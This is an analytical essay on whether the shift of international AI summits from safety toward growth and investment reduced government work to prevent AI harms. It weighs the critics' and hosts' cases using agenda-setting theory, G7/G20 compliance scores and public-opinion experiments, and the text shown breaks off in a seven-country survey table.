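# Whether the growth focus of AI summits crowds out work to prevent harm

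## The AI summits and the claim that growth pushed out safety

National governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since 2023. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. Ministers and company heads at Bletchley talked mainly about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but those in New Delhi less than two and a half years later talked mainly about investment, adoption and access.

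Critics think growth has displaced safety in the work of governments as well as on the summits' programmes. They argue that governments that focus on growth do less to prevent harm: less testing, research, standard-setting, law-making and enforcement, and less help for victims. The hosts agree that the summits' focus changed, but not that safety suffered as a result.

### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

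The Bletchley summit was deliberately small. The organisers planned for about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), and about 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Governments there commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and agreed with the leading companies that states would test the next generation of models before release. Britain also launched the first AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

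At the Seoul summit, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises to set risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks. France then renamed the event. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that President Macron used the Paris meeting to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and that the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund. India renamed the summit again and opened it to the public.

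| Date | Host | Official name | Delegates | Endorsers | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | About 150 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risk; plan for state-led testing |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit | — | — (27 countries took part) | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
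| 10–11 February 2025 | France | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 | 61, without the US and the UK | Joint declaration on inclusive AI |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | About 35,000 | 88 on 21 February; 91 on 24 February, with the US and the UK | New Delhi Declaration, a set of voluntary initiatives |

The Seoul and Paris country counts come from Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Estimates of the Delhi crowd differ by more than a factor of ten because they count different things. A Politico article, published in Ukrainian by iPress as *Глобальні зусилля із забезпечення безпеки ШІ збилися з курсу* ("Global efforts to make AI safe have gone off course"), compared 35,000 delegates in Delhi with 150 at Bletchley. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reports over 250,000 registered attendees. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit*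 (2026) reports more than 500,000 footfalls, a measure that counts people again each day they return. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants. The delegate figure makes the fairest comparison because Bletchley was a closed meeting, and even by that measure attendance rose more than two hundredfold.

The list of endorsers also grew after the Delhi meeting ended. India's IT ministry counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026 and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An undated list below the declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture.

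These totals are a poor guide to how much governments agreed to do about risk, because it is easy to endorse a text that requires little. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the Delhi text. As Anda Bologa pointed out for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the Delhi text creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Bletchley's list is short partly because few governments were invited.

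### The critics' case

Many critics say the summits turned away from safety in Paris. RUSI wrote that the organisers there had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussions of risk. Participating organisations hired hotel rooms around the city to present work on security threats and company safety frameworks, and the new International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Bletchley, was presented in a back room. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, MLex reported, and negotiators watered down even a modest mention of safety in an early draft of the declaration. Claire Fernandez, then director of the digital-rights network EDRi, told MLex that the summit had ignored AI's harms to people and the environment.

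A year later, Sinha (2026) argued in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to Be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the shift from safety and regulation to innovation had reached its "logical conclusion" in Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo saw the same shift and also alleged corporate capture. The older term, regulatory capture, means shaping rules or agencies to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. They argued that companies had come to control even the vocabulary, so that a word like "sovereignty" could be used to sell proprietary systems that governments cannot audit.

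A more institutional version of the complaint does not assume that anyone acted in bad faith. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued that no other forum offered the series' focus on the most capable systems, among the few countries and companies that build them. They warned that this focus could drift as rival forums multiplied. They compared the series with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, whose success they attributed partly to its clearly defined scope. They proposed splitting the summit into a core track on governing advanced AI and a wider track on public benefit.

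In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Nicolas Miailhe of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, who co-wrote the memo, worried that the Delhi agenda's seven working groups could lead to "dilution". Lucia Velasco pointed to an underlying difficulty in the same article: an AI superpower has little reason to discuss national security with a country that has no advanced AI of its own.

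Most of this evidence concerns the summits' meetings, speeches and draft texts. It shows fairly well that safety lost its prominent place at the summits, but not whether any laboratory ran fewer tests as a result.

The first summit's approach to safety was also more disputed than the critics' story suggests. Before Bletchley, more than 100 civil society groups called the summit "a missed opportunity" and complained that it marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, as NEN reported. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, part of the objection was that speculative future risks had taken the place of harms already happening. The first accusation of crowding out in this series was therefore that one kind of safety work had displaced another. Less talk about catastrophic risk could in principle leave room for work on fraud or discrimination, so anyone testing the claim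 has to specify which harm they mean.

### The hosts' case

India's organisers did not see the summit as a retreat from safety. Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission and a lead organiser, told Transformer that the summit had three goals: to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as a supplier of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, particularly for the global south. Singh responded to the suggestion that this lacked focus by calling the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive". The large crowd was also intended. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, described the open doors as a deliberate effort to democratise the event, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

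The agenda was wide because the organisers thought the earlier summits had dealt with the dangers of a technology that much of the world could not yet get, and had left out access and development, which most countries wanted to discuss. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* describes how India therefore used its turn as host to recast the debate around social empowerment, energy efficiency and equitable access. People who work on AI governance concede part of the point. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a policy non-profit, told Transformer that the safety field had done a poor job of bringing in the global south and called this "a flaw".

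To say that development was "left out" is a little too strong. The British chair's summary recorded a good deal of discussion about developing countries' lack of access, and Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. But the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out a work programme with two items, a shared scientific understanding of risk and national policies built on it. The declaration has warm paragraphs about development but does not make it a work item. On that reading, the organisers were right about the part that mattered most, the list of things governments had agreed to work on.

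Singh was relaxed about safety. He said the security of frontier models remained "on the table". A working group chaired by Brazil and Japan was handling it and was to produce a shared collection of tools for evaluating models and reducing bias. But Singh argued that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley and that in two years the worst had not happened. That last argument is weak, because two quiet years are little evidence about risks that grow as models become more capable. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned just the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest systems.

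European motives were different. A speaker on a Carnegie Endowment podcast who had attended all four summits attributed the shift toward growth at Paris to a growing sense, especially in Europe, that nobody wanted to be known only as a regulator for long. The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit reject the idea of a trade-off between growth and safety. They have set two priorities for Geneva, prosperity for all and the trustworthy and safe use of AI, and the Swiss minister Albert Rosti argued that responsible innovation and technological progress reinforce each other, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

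### The claim as a chain of causes

Set out in full, the critics' claim has four causal steps:

commercial pressure → framing → attention → resources and rules → harm

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, such as growth or danger, count for more than others. An agenda is the set of issues that a government or forum is attending to at a given time. Each causal link in the claim that growth pushed out safety can be false even if the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

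Commercial pressure changed the framing only if companies pushed for talk of growth and governments shifted because of that push. Lobbying and attendance records are relevant evidence, but they cannot settle the question alone, because a president who wants data centres at home could favour talk of growth without being lobbied.

A focus on growth could reduce attention to safety in two ways. People who hear AI described as an economic opportunity may worry less about its dangers, though they may be able to keep both in mind. Busy ministries may also drop safety to work on growth. Experiments and surveys can test the first possibility, and studies of how legislatures and governments divide their time can test the second.

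The claim also requires that less attention to safety at summits leads to less work to prevent harm. It might not, because a finance ministry or a parliament may decide a safety institute's budget, staffing and legal powers without considering what ministers said in Delhi. The relevant evidence is budgets, headcounts, statutes and whether promises were kept.

Last, the claim requires that the lost work had been preventing harm. People are worse off if a regulator stops pursuing a type of fraud it had been catching, but not if a voluntary pledge lapses that a company would have ignored anyway.

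Each uncertain link makes the whole chain less likely to hold. If a reader gives each of the four links a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Strong evidence that summit language changed raises only one of those four probabilities.

### Crowding out and its rivals

Crowding out here means that less harm-prevention work is done than would have been if attention or resources had not gone to growth. Nobody observes how much work would have been done otherwise. If a safety institute's budget rises from 50 to 60 million but would have reached 80 million without the turn to growth, that is crowding out, even though the budget went up. If the budget instead falls from 50 to 40 million because a new government is cutting every agency, safety work loses funding, but growth has not crowded it out.

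The best evidence that a focus on growth crowds out safety work would be a documented case in which officials moved staff, money or parliamentary time from safety to growth, and safety work then shrank in that country but not in similar countries that hadn't made the change.

The change of tone has three competing explanations, and different ones may be true in different countries or for different kinds of work.

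Broadening means that governments added new issues, so safety's share of the agenda fell but the amount of safety work did not. Delhi gave safety one of its seven working groups, about 14 percent if all seven counted equally, but one-seventh of a very large event can still be more than the whole of a small one. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute described the change in these terms, as a move from a narrow focus on safety to a wider pursuit of impact, in the Politico article that iPress carried. Steady or rising absolute numbers of tests, researchers and enforcement cases would support this account, but percentages cannot, because they don't measure the amount of safety work.

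Relocation means that safety work left the summits and continued in other bodies, laws or meetings, and there are signs of this. Alanoca and Okolo noticed that events outside the official programme had become more formal venues for the ethics and safety communities. The Brookings commentators noted that the American safety institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convened an international network of such bodies. For relocation to explain the change, an increase elsewhere has to match the decline at the summits, in the same kind of work and with comparable authority. A seminar in a Paris hotel involves the same kind of work but probably lacks comparable authority.

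In the common-cause explanation, a third factor, such as an election or a rival's progress, changed both the summit agenda and national policy. The Politico article suggests several such factors: a White House close to technology companies, a better understanding of what AI could do to the world economy, and harsher geopolitics. Timing is the best clue. If governments loosened their rules before the summit that supposedly distracted them, or if governments that paid the summits little attention loosened theirs just as much, the agenda did not cause the policy change. In that case, putting safety back at the top of the programme in Geneva would do little to revive work on preventing harm.

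## What research in other policy fields shows about agendas and outcomes

Four AI summits are too few to show statistically how a change of agenda affects policy. In other fields, political scientists have studied decades of leaders' speeches, front pages, opinion polls and court sentences. Their results bear on the two middle steps of the critics' argument, that a focus on growth takes attention from safety and that this loss of attention leads to less work to prevent harm.

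### Why attention is scarce

A prime minister's time is limited, even if the government can hire more inspectors. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, built a general theory of policy on such limits. Officials receive far more information than they can act on, so they ignore most of it for long periods and then overreact when something finally gets their attention. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. It would explain why most policies barely change from year to year while a few change suddenly. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, noted that such claims were still unsubstantiated and tested them on media coverage and hearings in the US Congress.

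Attention is scarcest at the top of government. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) explain in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government* that ministries and committees handle hundreds of issues in parallel, while a president or prime minister takes them a few at a time. A safety institute can therefore go on testing models while its head of government talks about data centres. Safety and growth compete for attention only when the institute needs something from the top, such as new legal powers. If the theory is right, most existing safety programmes should continue unchanged for years after growth joins the agenda, while a few are abruptly overturned. A slow, even decline would be evidence against the theory.

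Earlier work by the same two political scientists on nuclear power and pesticides provides a precedent for the critics' claim. As Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun recount in *The Decline of the Death Penalty*, American officials helped these industries develop when press coverage was enthusiastic and regulated them when it was critical. This closely resembles the AI case, because the promise and the danger came from the same technology. But a reactor accident could turn reporters and regulators against nuclear power at the same time, without either group influencing the other.

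John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on timing. Kingdon argued that a government takes up an issue when three things coincide: a problem that people recognise, a proposal that is already worked out, and a favourable political mood. These moments, called policy windows, usually close quickly. On this theory, a turn to growth does most damage to safety proposals that no government has yet adopted, because an institute that already has staff and a budget doesn't need an open window to carry on. Safety advocates can also use a growth window, for instance by attaching testing requirements to a bill that funds AI adoption.

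Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, made the boldest claim, that attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain it only if another loses it. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Survey respondents who could name any number of important problems named no more than four or five on average. If Zhu is right, attention gained by growth must come from some other issue, but that could be privacy or AI in schools rather than safety.

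Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. With a single rival issue, the model is:

change in P = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

Here P is the percentage of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and M is the number of news stories about it. Q and N are the corresponding percentage and number of stories for the rival issue. All the values on the right side of the equation come from the week before. The first product represents people who switch from the rival issue because of the news, and the second represents those who switch to the rival.

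Over the 48 weeks Zhu studied, news about the deficit drew public concern away from the war, and vice versa. But news about either one made people more concerned about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters' speculation about the effects on the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as zero-sum, although two of those, the effects of recession news on concern about the deficit and the war, were not statistically significant. Zhu also had only sixteen polls and interpolated between them to get weekly figures.

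Growth and safety in AI could be related in the same way as the war and the recession. For example, a story about a large new data centre may include a paragraph on what could go wrong with the models it runs, and leave readers more worried.

Later studies mostly find that issues compete. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mainly compete for the American public's attention, and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Issues involving material values were more likely to compete, while "postmaterialist" ones were more likely to reinforce each other. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park) found some displacement in South Korean news, blogs and Twitter posts after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014.

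Those studies describe the public and the press. Jennings and colleagues looked at governments, using about 50,000 statements from the annual policy speeches of leaders in Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sorted the statements into 19 topics and measured how evenly each speech spread its attention, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is each topic's share of the speech. H is 0 for a speech about a single topic and 2.94 for one that treats all 19 equally. Speeches that gave more space to the economy had lower entropy. The estimated coefficient was −0.573, so a rise in the economy's share from 10 to 30 percent goes with a fall in H of about 0.11. Defence, foreign affairs and the running of government also narrowed the agenda. Education, the environment, and science and technology went with broader speeches, which suggests that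 leaders turn to such "selective" topics when the core business of the state leaves them room.

This is direct evidence of crowding out at the top of government, but the effect of the economy is modest. It is only borderline significant when Denmark is excluded, and the result for defence disappears when the United States is excluded. Some of the effect is also arithmetic, because giving more space to a topic that already fills a large part of a speech makes the speech less even, whatever happens to the other topics. Jennings and colleagues concluded that core topics take space from selective ones and not from each other. If so, AI safety is vulnerable as long as leaders treat it as a technology issue, and less vulnerable once they treat it as a national defence issue.

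### Share against amount

Zero-sum reasoning applies only where the total is fixed. Suppose all 150 delegates at one meeting work on safety, and 5 percent of the 35,000 delegates at a later one do. The totals are roughly those of Bletchley and Delhi, but the 5 percent is hypothetical. Safety's share falls from 100 percent to 5 while the number of people working on it rises from 150 to 1,750, so a critic who cited the share and a host who cited the number would both be right.

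Something similar has happened at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU. Scott's *G7 France* reports that AI made up over 85 percent of the leaders' 33 technology commitments in 2024 and just over 67 percent of their 70 in 2025. AI's share fell, but the number of AI commitments rose from about 28 to about 47.

A summit host can make room for more delegates by renting a bigger hall, but it can't expand leaders' time in the same way. If heads of government have six hours together and spend them all on safety, adding six more topics of equal weight would leave about 51 minutes for safety.

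The length of a negotiated text is somewhat more flexible, since diplomats can always add paragraphs. Kirton (2026) reports in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* that the leaders of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, made 95 commitments in 2008 and 531 in 2017. But every delegation has to accept every sentence, and demanding sentences take longer to agree on. IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), a South African think tank's study of the Johannesburg G20 declaration, lists the trade-off between ambition and agreement among its main lessons. Negotiators may therefore add a paragraph on safety to a longer text without agreeing to any safety obligation.

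The G20's history is the closest precedent for the AI summits. Its leaders first met in 2008 to address a single kind of harm, the financial crisis, and 57 of their 95 commitments dealt with financial regulation. By 2024, the agenda had grown to include climate, health, gender and many other topics, and only 2 of 174 commitments dealt with financial regulation. Adding topics would lower the share of financial commitments but not their number, and both fell sharply, so a broader agenda alone can't explain the decline. The new topics may have crowded out financial regulation, but governments had also written many of the post-crisis rules by then and had less to promise, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, continues the work between summits. Counting commitments can't distinguish between these explanations, and counting safety paragraphs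 in AI summit declarations will have the same limitation.

### Framing and death sentences

The best evidence that reframing an issue can change what a state does comes from American courts. For decades Americans argued about whether the death penalty was moral and constitutional. In the late 1990s the main argument became that a fallible justice system was sending innocent people to death row. Baumgartner and colleagues call this the innocence frame.

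To measure it, they coded the abstracts of 3,939 *New York Times* stories from 1960 to 2005 for 65 arguments. They then calculated a "net tone" for each year, the number of stories favourable to the death penalty minus the number against. Net tone fell from +36 in 1992 to −105 in 2000.

They then used a regression to predict the number of death sentences in each year from 1961 to 2005 from the previous year's sentences, net tone, homicides and public opinion, adjusting for the suspension of the death penalty in the 1970s. Each extra favourable story went with 0.453 more death sentences the following year, so a swing of 141 stories in the other direction corresponded to about 64 fewer. About 32 percent of any change in sentencing carried over into the next year, which made the long-run effect 1/(1 − 0.316), or about 1.46, times as large, at 93 fewer death sentences a year. In the same model,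 the Supreme Court's suspension of the death penalty had a long-run effect of 99, while a change across the whole range of homicide levels in the period, from about 8,500 to 24,700 a year, had an effect of only 20.

Death-row exonerations had no significant effect when Baumgartner and colleagues added them to the model, even with net tone left out. This counts against the objection that the facts changed along with the framing because courts were clearing more prisoners. Newspaper coverage did change, from an average of three stories for each prisoner exonerated between 1973 and 1991 to 40 for each one exonerated between 1999 and 2005.

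This is a strong result for a field where most evidence is anecdotal, but it rests on 44 yearly observations. In the versions that include exonerations, which cover only 32 years, the estimate for tone is significant only at the 10 percent level. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for homicides and public opinion are biased, because death sentences help to predict both, though a fuller model led them to almost identical conclusions. The study is also observational. If prosecutors were becoming less willing to pursue expensive capital trials for some other reason, and reporters noticed, the model could wrongly attribute that change to press coverage.

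Framing has much less effect in some other settings. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters who read an argument for either side fell back on their existing party loyalties. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found that framing had real but limited effects.

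These findings are compatible with the death-penalty study. The innocence frame had several years to take effect and, by 2000, hardly any competition, whereas Swiss voters had heard both sides before the experiment started. Talk of AI's economic promise has always competed with warnings about AI, which also get plenty of coverage. That is a reason to expect smaller effects than in the American courts, though only experiments on AI framing can show how people respond to the two messages together.

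### Whether governments keep summit promises

A summit devoted entirely to safety would still prevent little harm if governments forgot their promises on the way home. Two research groups at the University of Toronto check whether they do, one for the G7 and one for the G20. After each summit they pick some of the leaders' commitments and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. They convert the average score S into a percentage:

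P = 50 × (S + 1)

A government that starts work on everything and finishes nothing therefore scores 50 percent, which sounds better than it is.

The figures below come from the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026), the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur 2025), and the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (G20 Research Group), along with Kirton's count of the New Delhi commitments.

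| Summit | Commitments made | Commitments scored | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | 242 | 9 | 85% |
| G20 Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 174 | 13 | 70% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | 148 | 20 | 80% |

Over the longer run, compliance with summit commitments averages 71 percent for the G20, across 447 assessments, and 78 percent for the G7, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France*. Scores vary widely between members. On the Rio commitments, Brazil and the EU scored 92 percent and the United States 27 percent.

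Easy promises raise these numbers, which makes them weaker evidence against the view that summit promises are empty. Wu and Kaur explain that the researchers choose commitments partly because members can comply with them to some degree within a year, which tends to exclude slow and difficult ones. Vague wording also makes promises easier to keep. At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders promised to take actions that support biodiversity, and all eight members scored 100 percent because almost any conservation programme would satisfy that promise. They also promised a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum standard, and averaged 31 percent on that more specific commitment.

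The objection doesn't hold everywhere. Kirton reports that G20 members have complied better with more specific commitments on health and on reform of the international financial institutions. Precise wording may help officials who want to act, even if it also makes inaction easier to see.

A harder problem is that the scores can't show whether a promise made any difference. A government gets full marks for keeping a promise to do what it had already planned. The two Kananaskis commitments that named AI, to help small and medium-sized firms adopt it and to use it in energy systems, each scored 88 percent. Governments had commercial reasons to do both without a summit. Neither concerned safety, and Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, observed that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions.

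Researchers disagree about whether a crowded agenda makes governments less likely to keep their commitments. According to Business Report (2025), a review of the G20's first full cycle of presidencies, which South Africa published in December 2025, attributed the forum's declining effectiveness partly to an overcrowded agenda, along with geopolitical tension and weak continuity between hosts. Kirton compared the review with the compliance data and tended to disagree. Macroeconomic policy has had the most commitments of any subject, 530, and the highest compliance, 81 percent. But development has had the second most, 415, and compliance there is only 68 percent. Causation could also run the other way, because leaders may promise most on the subjects where they already intend to act. Still, the comparison suggests that compliance on a subject suffers when leaders make fewer commitments on it,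 and that the number of commitments on other subjects matters less.

### What carries over to the AI summits

Leaders' time is as limited at an AI summit as at any other. Governments are also tempted to make easy promises, probably more so than at the G20, because the text has to suit the roughly 90 governments that endorse it.

The compliance averages for the G7 and G20 do not apply to AI summits, so AI promises cannot be assumed to be 70 or 80 percent fulfilled without checking each one. G7 and G20 members meet the same colleagues every year, and outside researchers publish their scores, though the G20 Research Group noted that very few of the commitments G20 leaders made in 2025 include a duty to monitor or report. The AI summits have changed their name, guest list and priorities with almost every host. Some of their most important safety promises also came from companies, while the Toronto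 method is designed to score governments.

The death-penalty result needs even more care when applied to AI summits. A juror who has read about wrongful convictions for years votes directly on a sentence, whereas a summit communiqué has no direct effect on a safety institute's budget. The people who set that budget may be influenced more by newspaper coverage at home than by anything ministers agree abroad.

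The summit texts are not binding, so dropping safety from one doesn't repeal any law or close any laboratory. But it does remove a deadline by which the host wants something to announce and ministers have a reason to press companies for it. The Bletchley and Seoul summits produced a testing plan and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments under such deadlines. If the summits' focus on growth has crowded out safety work, the first effect should therefore be fewer new safety agreements and institutes. Budget cuts at existing institutes should come later, if at all.

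## Experiments and surveys on whether one view of AI displaces another

Survey experiments can test whether talk of growth makes people worry less about AI's dangers, though most have studied ordinary citizens. The results so far suggest that people can worry about several dangers of AI at once, and that an optimistic message about the economy reduces their support for government action only slightly.

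### Extinction warnings and everyday harms

Before Bletchley, campaigners complained that talk of future catastrophe was distracting governments from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate harms, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and texts from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. Everyone then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, their likelihood within ten years, or their impact. Only the June experiment included all three ratings.

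The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They didn't lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in February and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in June.

One result did suggest displacement. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11. Its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans, since the June experiment had no British participants.

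Zhu's zero-sum theory does not fit these results well, because one worry grew while the other stayed about the same. Hoes was cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and advised readers to presume that claims of distraction are false.

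These studies provide little evidence on whether a focus on growth displaces concern about harm. One warning about AI can reinforce another because both present it as dangerous, but an economic message gives people a reason to be less afraid. The headlines about AI's benefits were a closer test, but the article's text gives no estimate of their effect on concern about risks. Rating scales also let people give every risk the highest score, while a minister with one slot in the legislative calendar has to leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly cautions that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

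### Promises of growth

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing the critics' claim. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and gave most of them a fictitious political statement about AI and automation. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic version predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

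In the control group, which read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0, so the warning had more effect than the promise when people read both. On this evidence, a summit speech that praises AI and mentions its risks in passing might slightly increase demand for government action.

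The optimistic statement didn't turn people against particular rules either. Its readers were slightly more favourable than the control group to regulating or breaking up big technology companies, though that result is borderline. They were also 3.3 points more likely to favour tax credits for innovation. The statement seems to have raised support for growth policies without reducing support for restrictions.

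The experiment is limited as evidence about the summits. Each statement contained a policy promise as well as a prediction, so the effect of framing alone is unknown. The statements were also about jobs, and someone reassured about employment might still want the government to test dangerous models.

Exposure is a harder problem, because participants read three paragraphs once, whereas the innocence frame in the American death-penalty debate took years to have its full effect. Years of growth messaging could add up to much more than 2.6 points. By 2024, people in the control group had also heard about AI's economic promise for years, and if this had already persuaded the most persuadable of them, the experiment would underestimate the total effect. But they had heard warnings for just as long, and the warnings moved people more.

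### A race with China

Politicians who oppose strict rules, especially in the United States, often argue that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. This may be more persuasive than an argument about growth alone, because it presents regulation itself as a danger.

An early American experiment, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found little sign of that. One group read a news article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar article quoting Stephen Hawking. The official's call changed little, and only the Musk article had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military AI investment by 27 percent. But all participants, including the control group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could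 not measure the effect of being told about a race.

A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a much bigger shift. At first, 66 percent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After the pollsters asked them to consider China becoming the world leader, limits still led, 50 percent to 33. The poll had no control group, and some people may have changed their answer because the second question hinted that they should.

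Ministers and legislators know more about AI policy than most survey respondents, and hear from more lobbyists. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether a growth or race frame lowers officials' support for regulating AI. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the closest study, a field experiment run with a think tank. The researchers emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy, and randomly varied whether the email emphasised technological competition or ethics. They also varied whether it contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. Compared with the background email, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that the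 competition and ethics frames were equally effective at raising engagement, among both Republicans and Democrats.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. A legislator may click on a story about a wrongful arrest and still vote against regulating facial recognition. The emails also went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when few state legislators had a settled view of AI. Still, the experiment shows that the competition frame had no inherent advantage in getting officials' attention.

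*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local officials' support for regulating AI rose between 2022 and 2023, while their expectations of AI's effect on the economy worsened. This is a little evidence that economic optimism holds back support for regulation, but ChatGPT was released between the two survey waves and could have caused both changes.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

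Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked instead which people want more, safety or innovation. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented options that differ in several features. Because the researchers assign the features at random, they can work out how much each one adds to an option's appeal without asking anyone to explain their choice.

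A survey in December 2025 covered 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

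People chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the gap for either of the other features, and it was similar in all three areas. It understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. In pairs that offered one of each, the figures imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61 percent of the time.

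| Country | Safety's lead over innovation (percentage points) | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5.54 |
| Germany | 21 | 5.30 |
| United States | 17 | 5.40 |
| South Africa | 14 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | 9 | 5.28 |
| India | 3 | 4.77 |
| China | 1 | 5.59 |

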